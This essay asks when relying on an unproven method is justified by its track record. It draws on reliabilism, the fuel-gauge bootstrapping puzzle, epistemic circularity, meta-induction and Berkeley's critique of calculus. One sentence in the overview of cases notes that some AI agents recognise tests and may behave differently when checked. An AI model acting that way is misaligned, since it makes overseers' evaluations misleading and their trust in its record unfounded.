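# Relying on Unproven Methods Because They Have Worked

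## Reliance, verification and track records

People often rely on a method that nobody can prove sound, because it has given good results so far. Mathematicians do this with axioms, and engineers do it with computer programs whose workings they cannot follow. This is a problem in the theory of knowledge because the track record covers only cases where someone could tell a good result from a bad one, while people mostly want the method for cases where no one can.

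Suppose a post office has a program that reads handwritten postcodes. Clerks have compared the program's reading with their own on 10,000 envelopes, and it was right every time. Nobody can prove that it will be right on the next envelope or explain in any detail how it tells a 1 from a 7. The manager has to decide whether the program may sort the night mail without a clerk watching.

The program's results on those 10,000 envelopes are its *track record*, meaning its results in past cases where someone could tell whether it was right. *Verification* means establishing that a method, or one of its outputs, is correct by a check that does not assume the method is reliable, such as the clerks' own reading. Checking the program against a second run of itself would assume that it is reliable, and philosophers call a record built that way bootstrapping. If the manager lets the program sort unseen,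 she *relies* on it, meaning she acts on its output without checking it.

### From checked cases to an unchecked one

If she decides in favour, her reasoning probably goes like this:

1. The program was right in the cases that the clerks checked.
2. Therefore the program is reliable: it is right in nearly all cases of the kind it will meet.
3. Therefore its reading of tonight's envelope, which nobody will check, is probably right.

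There are two places where this can fail. The move from checked successes to reliability goes wrong when the checked envelopes differ from the rest. Perhaps the clerks took them all from one district, or all in a week without Christmas cards. As Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, pointed out, people regard a conclusion from a random or varied sample as better justified than one from a biased sample, and biased samples do lead to more mistakes. He also observed how little attention the step usually gets: for the most part people just assume that the share of right answers seen so far will roughly hold in the long run. (David Hume's doubt whether past success supports any claim about the future would apply even to a perfect sample.)

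A program that is reliable overall may still be unreliable on tonight's envelope. Suppose a slightly worse program reads clean envelopes correctly 99.5 per cent of the time and smudged ones only half the time, and one envelope in a hundred is smudged. Its overall rate is 0.99 × 0.995 + 0.01 × 0.5, or about 99 per cent. The manager is right to call the program 99 per cent reliable, and a clerk holding a smudged envelope is also right to give the reading an even chance of being correct.

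A success rate describes one kind of case, but every case is of many kinds. Philosophers call this the generality problem. Goldman anticipated it, noting that a process described narrowly enough happens only once, and so is either perfectly reliable or perfectly unreliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) gives an example from Earl Conee and Richard Feldman, in which a man called Smith looks out of his window on a sunny afternoon and comes to believe that there is a maple tree near his house. The process behind his belief could be described as perception, vision, or seeing a maple in sunshine. Each has its own success rate, and philosophers still disagree about which one counts. The manager faces a more practical version of the problem. She would learn more about a smudged envelope from the rate for smudged envelopes than from the general rate,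 but the clerks have checked far fewer smudged ones.

### What someone can verify

Sometimes a proof covers the method as a whole. Mathematicians can prove that long multiplication gives the right product for any two numbers, so nobody needs a tally of its past successes. But such proofs also rely on methods. Since no one can test every number, mathematicians use techniques such as proof by contradiction, and Durán and Formanek (2018) note in *Grounds for Trust* that one can then ask what warrants those techniques.

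Durán and Formanek cite John Symons and Jack Horner, who argue that nobody could test every path through a large computer program within a human timescale. Such programs are often *opaque*, meaning that their users cannot inspect or understand the steps well enough to judge whether they are sound. Durán and Formanek describe two ways this can happen. The steps may be too fast or too numerous for anyone to see. Or a person may be able to see every step but lack the time to check them all, so publishing a program's code does not by itself make the program less opaque.

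A single output can sometimes be checked even when the method that produced it cannot. If a program returns 83 and 97 as the factors of 8,051, anyone can confirm the answer with one multiplication, although finding the factors takes a search. The check would work just as well if someone had guessed the numbers, so it doesn't depend on the method being reliable.

Other outputs can be checked only after someone has had to act on them. A farmer who must decide today what to do about her hay can't check a forecast of tomorrow's rain until tomorrow. The check comes too late for that decision, but it adds to the forecaster's record, which helps her with the next one. Some outputs can never be checked. If a doctor predicts that a patient will die without an operation, and the patient has the operation and lives, nobody learns whether the prediction was right.

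A track record therefore matters most when no one has a proof of the method or can check the present output in time. If a proof or a timely check is available, it is better than a track record.

### Belief, reliance and usefulness

The manager can rely on the program without believing each of its readings. Suppose she thinks a given reading is 99 per cent likely to be right. Acting on it is worthwhile, on average, as long as a mistake does less than 99 times as much harm as a correct reading does good. A late letter probably does less harm than that. If a hospital used the same program to read doses from handwritten prescriptions, the evidence for each reading might be just as strong, but acting on it would not be worthwhile because a wrong dose can do much more harm. Someone can also believe something without relying on it, like a pilot who is sure that her tanks are full but checks them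 anyway.

Philosophers make a related distinction between believing a claim and accepting it. According to Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* to a discussion of the philosopher Bondy's work, the two normally go together, but a person can do one without the other. When someone defends the use of an unproven method, it helps to ask whether the defence supports believing the method's output or accepting it, because a good argument for acting on the output may be a poor argument for believing it.

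Scientific theories can also be useful without being true. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) cites Ptolemy's Earth-centred model of the heavens as one that predicted with high accuracy but misconceived how the planets move. An astronomer who used Ptolemy's tables to find a planet in the night sky was relying on tables with a good record at that job. That record gave much weaker support to the claim that the planet circled the Earth, because a model that explained the motion differently could predict the same positions.

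### Whether the user needs a reason

Suppose that the postcode program is in fact reliable. Is the manager justified in believing its readings if she cannot explain why it works?

Goldman's paper is the classic source for *reliabilism*, the view that a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually yields true beliefs, whether or not the believer can show this. Goldman reached this view by asking what bad ways of forming beliefs have in common. Wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation produce errors much of the time, whereas perception, memory and good reasoning mostly do not. The process need not be perfect, so a justified belief can be false, and he thought it a mistake to expect a precise threshold for reliability. Reasoning and memory cannot turn false inputs into true outputs, so he required only that their outputs be mostly true when their inputs are.

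On this view, a person can have a justified belief without being able to defend it. Someone who learned a fact from excellent evidence but has since forgotten the evidence is still justified in believing it. Animals and young children also have justified beliefs, though they have no opinions about where their beliefs come from.

Internalists disagree, because they hold that whatever justifies a belief must be accessible to the believer. Laurence BonJour required that all the factors needed for justification be "cognitively accessible" to the person (quoted in Hauptli 2013, *Supplement to Lectures on BonJour's Structure of Empirical Knowledge*). His best-known example, reprinted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification*, is Norman, a completely reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence for or against his having such a power.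 Norman finds himself believing that the President is in New York. The belief is true and his clairvoyance produced it, but he can see no reason for it, and BonJour expected readers to agree that he isn't justified in holding it. *On Mr Truetemp's Lack of Virtue* discusses a similar character invented by Keith Lehrer. A surgeon implants a tiny, accurate thermometer in Mr Truetemp's head, and it makes him think of the correct temperature without his noticing the device.

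Reliabilists have several replies. *Reliabilism, truetemp and new perceptual faculties* argues that Lehrer's story leaves out so much that readers fill the gaps with mistaken assumptions about Truetemp's situation. Other philosophers point to people who reliably sort newly hatched chicks by sex without knowing how they do it. Some conclude from this example that a person can know something without believing it rationally, which concedes to internalists that reliability alone doesn't make a belief rational.

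Goldman himself added a condition for people who ignore warnings. In his example, Jones's parents falsely tell him that his memories of being seven are not real. Jones has every reason to trust them but keeps believing the memories. Although the memories are genuine, Goldman counts the beliefs as unjustified, because Jones would have given them up if he had properly used the evidence he already had. By the same standard, a manager who dismisses complaints about misdirected letters could not defend herself by pointing out that the program was reliable all along.

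Norman and Mr Truetemp are imperfect analogies for the manager because neither has a track record. If Norman had written down his hunches for a year and compared them with the newspapers, he would have a reason he could state for trusting them. Goldman makes much the same point in a footnote about a world where wishes tend to come true. He says that people there who learned this by induction, and based their beliefs on it, would uncontroversially be justified. The manager's 10,000 envelopes give her a reason to think the program works, though she can't explain why it does.

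Not knowing how a method works seems to matter more when conditions change. In a later example of Goldman's, from the Stanford Encyclopedia's article on reliabilism, Henry watches his friend Geraldine sink more than 80 per cent of her shots at basketball. He could not describe her technique in any detail, but he can fairly conclude that she has a reliable one. This seems right for the conditions in which he watched her. If someone asks how she would do outdoors in a wind, he has little to go on, and some knowledge of her technique would help. Durán, who extends reliabilism to algorithms, says that reliability is not merely a matter of track record. He uses the term to mean a propensity to give true outputs in most cases, and past results are only evidence of that propensity.

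### Methods that come out of training

The postcode program is a *learned method*, a procedure that engineers found by searching for whatever does well on examples rather than designing it from known principles. A designed reader would contain written rules, for instance that a 7 has a bar across the top. For a learned reader, the engineers begin with a general formula that turns the brightness of the dots in an image into a guess from 0 to 9. The formula has many adjustable values, which are arbitrary at the start, so the first guesses are worthless. The engineers run the formula on thousands of images that people have labelled with the right digit. After each batch, a training routine measures the error and shifts every value slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. After enough rounds the guesses are good, and the final set of values is the method.

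The routine selects values by how well they reduce the error, regardless of why they do. If the person who wrote most of the 7s pressed hard on the pen, values that respond to dark ink will reduce the error, and training will keep them alongside values that respond to shape. At the extreme, the program could score perfectly on the training images by storing them with their labels, and be useless on new images.

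This is why engineers train a model on some labelled examples and count its mistakes on others they have held back. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025), the practice became the norm in the late 1980s through DARPA, the American defence research agency, which had spent years funding machine translation and vision research that promised a lot, and needed a way to measure progress. It has been the field's main form of evidence ever since. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an article from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes the rule as a simple trick in which engineers can do anything with the training set, and performance on the test set determines the ranking.

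A held-out score is a track record in the sense above, because somebody knows the right answers and the method did not have them. Its mathematics is short. For a method f and n held-out examples, each with an input xᵢ and a correct label yᵢ, the *empirical error* is

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where ℓ is a penalty, in the simplest case 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so that R̂ is just the share of mistakes. What people want to know is the *expected error*, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], the average penalty over the whole population from which the examples came. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions for reading one off the other:

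- The held-out examples are independent of the method, so nobody used them in training.
- They are independent draws from one and the same population.
- There are enough of them.

On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the best programs now reach about 99.87 per cent accuracy, or roughly 13 mistakes on the 10,000 test images. A different random choice of images would change that figure by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so the test has enough examples. The other two conditions are harder to meet. Researchers who try one program after another on the same test images gradually fit their programs to those images. And the post office will use its program on next year's mail, which may not resemble the envelopes in the test, a difference engineers call *distribution shift*. Even when all three conditions hold, the expected error is an average over a population, so the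 clerk can't use it to determine whether the program has read a particular smudged envelope correctly.

A good score also doesn't establish what the labels stand for. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to separate convicted or wanted people from everyone else. As Durán recounts, it scored 0.954 on a scale where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. When they retrained it on randomly assigned labels, accuracy fell to 48 per cent, so the network had evidently found some real difference between the two groups of photographs. That difference may not have been criminality. Wu and Zhang tried to rule out effects of lighting and camera angle, but any remaining difference in how the two sets of photographs were obtained would also have passed the random-label test. Durán goes further and denies that a face could justify the belief that someone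 is a criminal, however accurate the network was. His case is easier to accept because he also doubts that the accuracy would hold for a larger and more varied set of faces.

### The ten cases

The cases that follow differ mainly in what anyone could verify, and when. A driver has nothing to check a fuel gauge against. Early users of calculus could check many of its answers one at a time, long before anyone could justify the method. In set theory, mathematicians defended the axiom of choice partly by what it let them prove. Nearly all of mathematics uses the standard axioms of set theory as a whole, known as ZFC, without a proof that they are free of contradiction. Newton's theory of gravity had one of the best records in science when astronomers turned to it to explain irregularities in the orbits of Uranus and Mercury.

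The other five concern computers. Learned predictors are used in weather forecasting, where the outcome arrives within days, and in hospitals, where it may arrive late or be altered by treatment. The failures that matter most in driverless cars are rare, so it is hard to say how long a track record has to be. An overseer has to decide what to do about a program when nobody knows why it works. OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts contain arguments that a reader with enough time could check without trusting the model that wrote them. Some AI agents can tell when someone is testing them, so they may behave differently in the cases people check.

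## A fuel gauge checked only against itself

The post office clerks could have caught any mistake the program made, because they read the envelopes themselves. In 2000 the philosopher Jonathan Vogel described a driver who builds a perfect record for her fuel gauge by checking it only against its own readings.

The driver, Roxanne, has a reliable gauge, but she has never looked into whether it is reliable and has no evidence either way. Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, sets out her reasoning on a day when the needle points to F:

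1. The gauge reads "F".
2. The tank is full.
3. So on this occasion the gauge matches the tank.

On other days the needle points elsewhere, but she always reaches the same third line. After some weeks, having never put a dipstick in the tank, she notes that the gauge has matched the tank every time she looked. She infers that it always does, and concludes that it is reliable.

Most philosophers agree that Roxanne has learned next to nothing about her gauge, but they disagree about where she went wrong, because each step looks reasonable. She can see the needle, a reading of "F" does match a full tank, and everyone generalises from many cases. Titelbaum shows that the problem remains even if she doesn't generalise. Suppose she somehow knows that her gauge is either always right or always wrong. Then she can deduce from a single reading that it is always right.

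### Where Roxanne goes wrong

A reliabilist has to say that Roxanne's belief that the tank is full is justified, since it comes from a reliable gauge, and the rest of her reasoning then goes through. Vogel took the absurd result as a reason to reject reliabilism. Goldman's extra condition about ignored warnings doesn't help, because Roxanne has had no warnings. A reliabilist could count her mere lack of evidence as a warning, but Titelbaum thinks that would go against the spirit of reliabilism.

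Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the problem extends well beyond reliabilism, and called it the problem of easy knowledge. *First Reflections on the Problem of Easy Knowledge* (McBride, 2017) retells his example. Cohen's son wants a red table, and worries that the one in the shop is a white table with red lights shining on it. His father reasons that the table looks red, so it is red, so it isn't a white table under red lights. This shouldn't settle the boy's worry, yet the reasoning requires only that something's looking red is enough to justify believing that it is red. Cohen concluded that the problem arises for every theory on which a source can justify beliefs before the person has any reason to think the source reliable.

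In a later paper, *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification*, Cohen (2010) imagined testing his own colour vision the way Roxanne tests her fuel gauge. Someone across the room holds up cards, and for each one he notes how it looks, concludes that it is that colour, and records that his eyes got it right. If red things always looked green to him, he would still record a correct result for every card. He grants that if no card seemed to change colour while he looked, and nothing else odd happened, he would learn a little, but not nearly enough to conclude that his colour vision is reliable.

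Cohen thinks Roxanne already goes wrong when she infers how full the tank is from the needle, because she has no prior reason to trust the needle. Requiring a prior reason is harder to accept for eyesight than for a gauge, since it's hard to see how anyone could get a reason to trust their eyes without already having used them or some other sense. Titelbaum cites an argument by James Van Cleve that any theory immune to bootstrapping leads to scepticism. Some philosophers avoid this by holding that people have a reason to trust perception that doesn't come from experience.

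Others have objected to a later step in Roxanne's reasoning. One proposal is that she cannot combine her beliefs as she does. When she read the gauge, she was considering only possibilities in which it was right, such as "F" with a full tank and "½" with a half-full one. Once she asks whether the gauge is reliable, she also has to consider mismatches, which her readings do not rule out. The drawback of this proposal is that she could be justified in believing two things but not what follows from them.

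Vogel later proposed that nobody can establish that a rule is reliable by using that rule, which would block Roxanne's final inference. Cohen replied by imagining an oracle who tells him that his colour vision is reliable if it is ever right a certain number of times in a row. He could then go through the cards and deduce that it is reliable. This would be just as absurd, so the fault must lie before the final inference. He also asked why someone should be able to use a rule to establish its perfect record but not its reliability. Douven and Kelp (2013), in *Proper bootstrapping*, think a complete ban on this kind of reasoning goes too far, and that fairly modest restrictions are enough to rescue reliabilism.

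Titelbaum's own diagnosis concerns the procedure as a whole. Roxanne can work out before she starts that she will judge the gauge to match the tank every time, whatever it reads. If the gauge is reliable, she will supposedly end up with a justified belief that it is, and if it is unreliable, she will never find out. He calls this a *no-lose investigation* and argues that, apart from a few odd cases involving things like memory loss, no correct theory of justification should permit one. His example is a king who wants to know whether his new jester, Giacomo, is a ladies' man. The king orders him to tell true stories of his conquests if he is one, and to invent convincing stories if he isn't. Giacomo is in fact a ladies' man and every story he tells is true, but the king still has no more reason to believe it than he had before dinner. (For a similar reason a theory that proved its own consistency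 would be little comfort, since an inconsistent theory proves everything.)

Suppose Roxanne starts out thinking her gauge is equally likely to be good or faulty. Suppose also that a good gauge agrees with a dipstick 95 per cent of the time, and a faulty one agrees 25 per cent of the time by luck. Each agreement multiplies the odds that the gauge is good by 0.95/0.25, or 3.8, so five in a row bring them to about 800 to 1. If the first check had disagreed, the odds would have dropped to 1 to 15. But if she checks the gauge against itself, it is certain to pass whether it is good or faulty. Each pass therefore multiplies the odds by 1, and they are still even after a thousand readings.

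This seems to capture what the dipstick adds: the result has to be more likely if the gauge works than if it doesn't. Less direct checks can meet that standard too. If the needle still pointed to F after 300 miles, Roxanne would have a good reason to doubt the gauge, and running out of petrol with the needle at half would prove it wrong. Titelbaum has to rule out such clues by supposing that her brother drives the car or partly fills it before each reading, so that she can't expect any pattern. Real drivers usually have such clues.

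### Sources that have no dipstick

Some sources of belief may leave everyone in Roxanne's position. Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, asked how anyone could build a track record for sense perception. Suppose you believe there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window. I can check by looking, but then I am using perception too. I could set up a camera, but somebody would have to look at the photograph. Arguing that perception must be reliable because it lets people predict and control events has the same problem, since they have to look to see whether their predictions came true.

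Suppose someone nevertheless collects a large, carefully chosen sample of perceptual beliefs, finds that 97 per cent of them were true, and concludes that perception is reliable. That conclusion isn't one of the premises, so the argument isn't circular in the way that "p, therefore p" is, but the person takes perception to be reliable in accepting the premises. Alston called this *epistemic circularity*. He called a source *basic* if any otherwise good argument for its reliability has to use premises drawn from that source. He thought it plausible that perception, memory, introspection, deduction and induction are all basic.

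Surprisingly, he also thought that such a circular argument could justify its conclusion. Suppose people are justified in believing what they see as long as they have no reason to doubt it. Then they are justified in accepting the premises about goldfinches and trees before they have considered whether perception is reliable, and the premises can support the conclusion in the ordinary way. Cohen finds the same reasoning absurd in the case of the colour cards. They disagree about whether a source can justify beliefs before anyone has a reason to trust it.

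Alston uses a regress to argue that seeing a tree can justify me in believing there is a tree, even if I have no justified belief that seeing is reliable. If I needed that second belief, it would seem arbitrary not to require a third, that seeing combined with the second belief is reliable, and so on. At some point a condition has to be enough without a further belief about its reliability, and Alston saw no reason not to accept that at the beginning.

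Alston admitted that the argument can't persuade anyone who really doubts their senses, because that person won't accept its premises. And someone who insists on defending every premise in turn will soon have to use the reliability of perception as a premise, which makes the argument circular in the ordinary sense. Alston thought no belief could survive the demand to defend every premise. He didn't think this made people's beliefs unjustified, because a person can be justified in a belief without being able to show it.

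The main difficulty with this defence is that it can be made for too many sources. Alston later accepted that crystal-ball gazing could be defended in the same way if it were reliable. A gazer with a reliable ball and a gazer with a worthless one would offer the same argument, and neither could tell from it which kind of ball she had. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* cites a comparison by the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid, who thought it ridiculous to check whether a man is honest by asking him.

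A fuel gauge isn't basic in Alston's sense, because Roxanne can check it by opening the tank. Even if he is right that people may trust their eyes without an independent check, that gives her little excuse for not checking the gauge when she can.

### Induction and its own past success

Induction, or reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones, is the largest example of a method people use to support itself. David Hume argued that anyone who expects bread to nourish them tomorrow because it did yesterday assumes that nature will keep behaving the same way. Logic alone can't establish this assumption, because supposing that nature changes involves no contradiction. Experience can't establish it either, because any argument from nature's past behavior to its future behavior already relies on it.

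In the 1950s Max Black nevertheless tried to defend induction by its record. His rule was roughly that if most of the As observed under varied conditions have been B, the next A will probably be B. He then applied the rule to itself, arguing that it had led from true premises to true conclusions in most of its past uses, so it would probably do so next time. Black denied that this was circular, since the argument uses the rule without including it as a premise.

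Wesley Salmon replied that a terrible rule can support itself in the same way. Under a counter-inductive rule, if most observed As have been B, the next A will probably not be B. Someone who followed this rule would expect the sun not to rise tomorrow, and would have been wrong every morning so far. But if most past uses of the rule have failed, the rule implies that its next use will probably succeed. If both rules can pass this test, passing it is no reason to prefer either.

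Black's argument is still better than Roxanne's in one respect. As Cohen notes in discussing Vogel, the defender of induction can verify each past prediction independently. People expected the sun to rise and then watched it rise, and the prediction could have failed, so induction has a real record of success. But Black had no argument that would persuade someone who didn't already reason inductively that this success would continue, since a counter-inductivist can draw the opposite conclusion from the same record.

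In the 1930s Hans Reichenbach argued that induction will succeed if any method does, having given up trying to show that it will succeed. He was considering how to estimate how often something happens in the long run, such as the share of days on which it rains. His rule was to use the share observed so far and keep correcting it. If the share eventually settles at some value, the rule's estimates will by definition get close to that value and stay there. If it never settles, there is no long-run value to find, so every method fails.

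In *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, Sterkenburg reviews several weak points in this argument. Infinitely many other rules would also reach the right value in the end, including rules that give absurd estimates for the first million years. More seriously, a method can succeed even if the share never settles. For example, a sequence could have one 0, two 1s, four 0s, eight 1s and so on, with each run twice as long as the last. The share of 1s would swing between about a third and two thirds for ever, but anyone who spotted the pattern could predict every digit. Logic also can't rule out a clairvoyant who sees what is coming. Reichenbach answered that an inductive reasoner would notice the clairvoyant's success and start to rely on her, which was a good idea, but he never made it precise.

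### Betting on whichever methods have done well

Gerhard Schurz took up Reichenbach's idea using prediction with expert advice, a branch of machine learning. He calls the approach *meta-induction* because it applies induction to methods of prediction rather than directly to events.

Suppose a woman has to give a probability of rain every day, and first sees the forecasts of m methods, such as a physicist's model, an almanac and a man who predicts rain from his bad knee. The next day she learns whether it rained, and each method incurs a loss between 0 and 1 according to how far off it was. Over n days, she wants to do nearly as well as whichever method turns out to be best.

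Copying the method with the best record so far often works, but it can go badly wrong if the lead keeps changing, because a forecaster may always switch to a method just before it fails. She can protect herself only by hedging, since no plan is safe if she has to answer a flat yes or no. Suppose one method always predicts rain and another always predicts dry weather. The weather could turn out the opposite of her forecast every day, even though one of the two methods would be right at least half the time.

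So she takes a weighted average of the forecasts, giving each method i a weight proportional to e^(−ηLᵢ), where Lᵢ is its total loss so far and η controls how sharply she penalises errors. If η is 0.2 and two methods have total losses of 20 and 30, the better one gets e², or about 7.4, times the weight of the other. If those were her only two methods, the better one would get about 88 per cent of the weight and the other about 12 per cent.

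The mathematics requires the loss to be *convex*, meaning that the loss of an average forecast is never greater than the average of the losses. The absolute difference between forecast and outcome is an example. Let W be the sum of e^(−ηLᵢ) over all the methods. It starts at m and shrinks as they make errors, but it is always at least e^(−ηL*), where L* is the total loss of the best method. Using convexity and a standard inequality for quantities between 0 and 1, one can show that on a day when her own loss is ℓ, W is multiplied by at most e^(−ηℓ + η²/8). If her total loss after n days is L, it follows that

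e^(−ηL*) ≤ W ≤ m · e^(−ηL + η²n/8).

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

L − L* ≤ (ln m)/η + ηn/8.

The right-hand side is smallest when η = √(8 ln m / n). Dividing by n then gives a limit on her *average regret*, or how much worse she did per day than the best method:

(L − L*)/n ≤ √(ln m / (2n)).

With 10 methods this comes to about 0.034 after 1,000 days and 0.011 after 10,000. So if the best method had an average loss of 0.20 over the first 1,000 days, hers was at most 0.234. Adding methods costs surprisingly little. With 1,000 of them the limit after 1,000 days is still only about 0.059. (This version of the bound requires her to choose η with n in mind, but Sterkenburg notes that she can get a similar guarantee by lowering η as she goes along.)

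The proof shows that the limit holds for every possible sequence of rainy and dry days, including one chosen by an enemy. It doesn't assume that the weather follows any pattern or that the future will resemble the past. Because the proof is deductive, Hume's argument doesn't apply to it.

David Wolpert, known for the "no free lunch" theorem, has objected. According to that theorem, all prediction methods do equally well on average if every possible sequence of outcomes is equally likely. Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, replies that his case doesn't depend on any view about which sequences are likely. His reply seems right about the bound. For yes-or-no events, treating all sequences as equally likely means treating the weather as a series of fair coin tosses, which nobody can predict. Hedging would then gain her nothing, but the bound would still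 limit what she could lose by it.

Schurz gets from the theorem to ordinary induction by observing that inductive methods have predicted better than the alternatives so far, so someone who weights methods by success will now favour induction. Sterkenburg takes "induction" here to mean scientific method, in competition with things like horoscopes. He thinks the argument comes closer to justifying induction than any before it, but points out that someone can give science the most weight without following its predictions. If science had 40 per cent of the weight and sixty rivals had 1 per cent each, the rivals could together outweigh it, so the argument requires science to have been far ahead. The argument also supports following science only for now, since a rival might start to do better next year. Henderson (2023), in *Crossing Levels*, questions whether the justification carries over from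 the weighting scheme to induction itself.

### What the guarantee needs

The bound compares the forecaster only with the methods on her list. If all ten predict badly, it guarantees only that she won't do much worse than the best of them. It also doesn't cover methods that nobody has thought of yet, and Sterkenburg argues that a justification of induction would need a guarantee that still holds when new methods appear.

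She must also find out each day whether it rained, because otherwise she can't calculate the losses that determine the weights. Suppose Roxanne fits ten fuel gauges to her car but still has no dipstick. She has no basis for changing the weights, so each gauge keeps a tenth of the total. If she scores all ten against the leftmost gauge, that gauge will never incur any loss and will come to dominate the average, however bad it is. If she scores them against their average, gauges that share a manufacturing fault may all do well. The theorem remains true in both cases, but it guarantees only that she will match her substitute for the true fuel level nearly as well as the best gauge does.

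If she can dip the tank only on some days, the bound applies only to the days when she does. She might always dip it at home, on level ground, and then rely on the gauge on hills, where it reads too high.

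## The calculus before it had foundations

Isaac Newton and Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz each developed calculus in the later seventeenth century to find such things as the slope of a curve at a point or the area beneath it. Its first users were better off than Roxanne, because they could check many of its answers by other means, but they had no convincing explanation of why the method worked. Developing a coherent foundation for it took nearly two hundred years, according to *Ghosts of Departed Errors* (Boman, 2017).

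Take the curve y = x², which gets steeper as x grows. To find its slope at a particular x, an early user would reason roughly as follows:

1. Increase x by a small amount, which Newton wrote as the letter o. The height goes from x² to (x + o)², which is x² + 2xo + o².
2. So the height has risen by 2xo + o².
3. Divide by o to get the rise per unit of x, which is 2x + o.
4. Drop the o. The slope is 2x, so at x = 3 it is 6.

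Step 3 divides by o, so it makes sense only if o isn't zero. Step 4 seems to require that o is zero, because otherwise the answer would be 2x + o. Newton said that the increment o vanishes, and he called the resulting rate of growth a *fluxion*. Leibniz and his followers wrote the increment as dx and treated it as an *infinitesimal*, a quantity smaller than any ordinary positive number but not zero.

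### Berkeley's objection

In *The Analyst* (1734), the philosopher George Berkeley addressed his criticism of the calculus to an "infidel mathematician" whose reputation for clear reasoning, he thought, was leading people away from religion. He wanted to show that mathematicians who scoffed at religious mysteries accepted equally obscure ones in their own work.

Berkeley's main principle was that anyone who derives a result from a supposition and then supposes the opposite must give up the result. So anyone who decides at step 4 that o is nothing has to go back to step 1, where x has not increased, the height has not risen, and there is nothing to divide. Berkeley remarked that such reasoning "would not be allowed of in Divinity". He asked whether these vanishing increments, which were neither finite, infinitely small, nor nothing, might be "the ghosts of departed quantities".

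Newton could not excuse the step by saying that o was tiny, because he had written that even the smallest errors matter in mathematics. Berkeley thought he had caught him hiding one. If the sides A and B of a rectangle grow by a and b, its area grows by aB + bA + ab, and Newton needed to get rid of ab. He did so by both starting and stopping half an increment early:

(A + a/2)(B + b/2) − (A − a/2)(B − b/2) = aB + bA.

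Newton's algebra is correct, but it gives the increase in area for a different rectangle. When the sides of a square grow from 10 to 11, its area increases by 21. Newton's method compares a square of side 9.5 with one of side 10.5, which gives a difference of 20. Berkeley understood why Newton wanted to do this but saw no justification for it.

Berkeley didn't dispute the results of calculus. He expected mathematicians to reply that their principles must be true because their conclusions were. He answered that a true conclusion can follow from false premises or a bad inference. For example, someone could argue that all fish are mammals and whales are fish, so whales are mammals. If mathematicians wanted to support their method by its results, they would be relying on induction and would have to stop claiming to have proved anything. Mathematicians later defended some axioms of set theory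 by their results.

Berkeley did not object to people using the rules. He allowed that a mathematician could calculate with fluxions much as a sailor can navigate by rules from astronomy that he doesn't understand. But he thought this made someone a skilled calculator, not a scientist. He suspected that Newton's followers were too hurried to notice the difference between a useful rule and a certain truth.

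### How two errors could cancel

Berkeley had to explain why reasoning he considered so bad kept giving the right answers. He proposed that it contained "a twofold mistake", with one error cancelling the other. His main example was the parabola y² = px. He worked in letters, but the argument is easier to follow with numbers, so the example here uses p = 1 and the point where x and y are both 1.

The problem is to find the *subtangent*, the distance along the x-axis from directly below the point to where the tangent crosses the axis. Apollonius had proved long before calculus that for this curve it is 2x, so here it is 2. A follower of Leibniz would treat a tiny stretch of the curve as a straight piece of the tangent, so by similar triangles the subtangent is y·dx/dy. The rules of calculus give dy = dx/(2y). Substituting this gives 2y², which is also 2 here.

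Now let dx be 3, which isn't small. The curve runs from (1, 1) to (4, 2), so it rises by 1. The tangent has a slope of ½, so over the same distance it rises by 1.5. The similar-triangle ratio holds for the tangent's rise, but the formula uses the curve's. With the curve's true rise of 1, the formula would give a subtangent of 3, which is wrong. But the calculus rule leaves out the square of dy, so it gives the curve's rise as 1.5 instead of 1. Putting this wrong rise into the wrong formula gives 3/1.5 = 2, which is the correct subtangent.

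Berkeley showed that on this curve the two errors are equal for any increment, even one a yard long. He concluded that the answer was right because the errors cancelled, not because the increment was infinitely small.

Berkeley proved that the two errors were equal by using Apollonius's theorem, which already gives the tangent. *Ten Misconceptions from the History of Analysis and Their Debunking* (2012) calls his doctrine circular for this kind of reason. That seems a little harsh if he only wanted to explain how a known answer came out right, but his explanation doesn't help with a curve whose tangent nobody has found by other means. Both errors are the same gap between the curve and its tangent, so they cancel whenever the calculus rule gives the tangent's slope. The original question was whether the rule always does. Douglas Jesseph notes in his 1992 edition of *De Motu and The Analyst*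 that Berkeley had no argument that the errors cancel in every application.

### The replies

James Jurin and John Walton replied to Berkeley almost at once. Newton's defenders soon disagreed among themselves about what he had meant, and Jurin and Benjamin Robins argued about it for several years in hundreds of pages of one journal. In 1744 Berkeley wrote that he had seen about twenty tracts on fluxions in ten years and that their authors contradicted each other.

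Colin Maclaurin's *Treatise of Fluxions* (1742) was a more serious attempt. He tried to put calculus on the same footing as the Greek method of exhaustion, which shows that a quantity has a certain value by ruling out every larger and smaller one. An argument of this kind for y = x² could go as follows. The curve bends upwards, so a line from the point at x to a point further along is steeper than the tangent, and a line from a point further back is shallower. Therefore, for every positive o,

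2x − o < slope of the tangent < 2x + o.

If the slope were larger than 2x by some amount d, choosing o = d/2 would make the right-hand inequality false. A slope smaller than 2x fails in the same way, so the slope is exactly 2x. This proof does not require setting o to zero.

Jesseph considers the proposals of Maclaurin, Robins and Roger Paman mathematically sound. None of them settled the matter, and in 1833 a commentator on Newton still wrote that nobody had answered Berkeley. *A Burgessian critique of nominalistic tendencies in contemporary mathematics and its historiography* (2011) quotes the historian Judith Grabiner, who thinks that no eighteenth-century mathematician answered Berkeley fully. Doing so would have required recognising that an equation about limits is shorthand for a sequence of inequalities.

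In France, Jean le Rond d'Alembert supposedly told people who doubted calculus to push on, and that faith would catch up with them. MacTutor, a history of mathematics website, quotes the remark but gives no source. D'Alembert also worked on the foundations himself, defining a limit as a magnitude that another can approach as closely as anyone likes.

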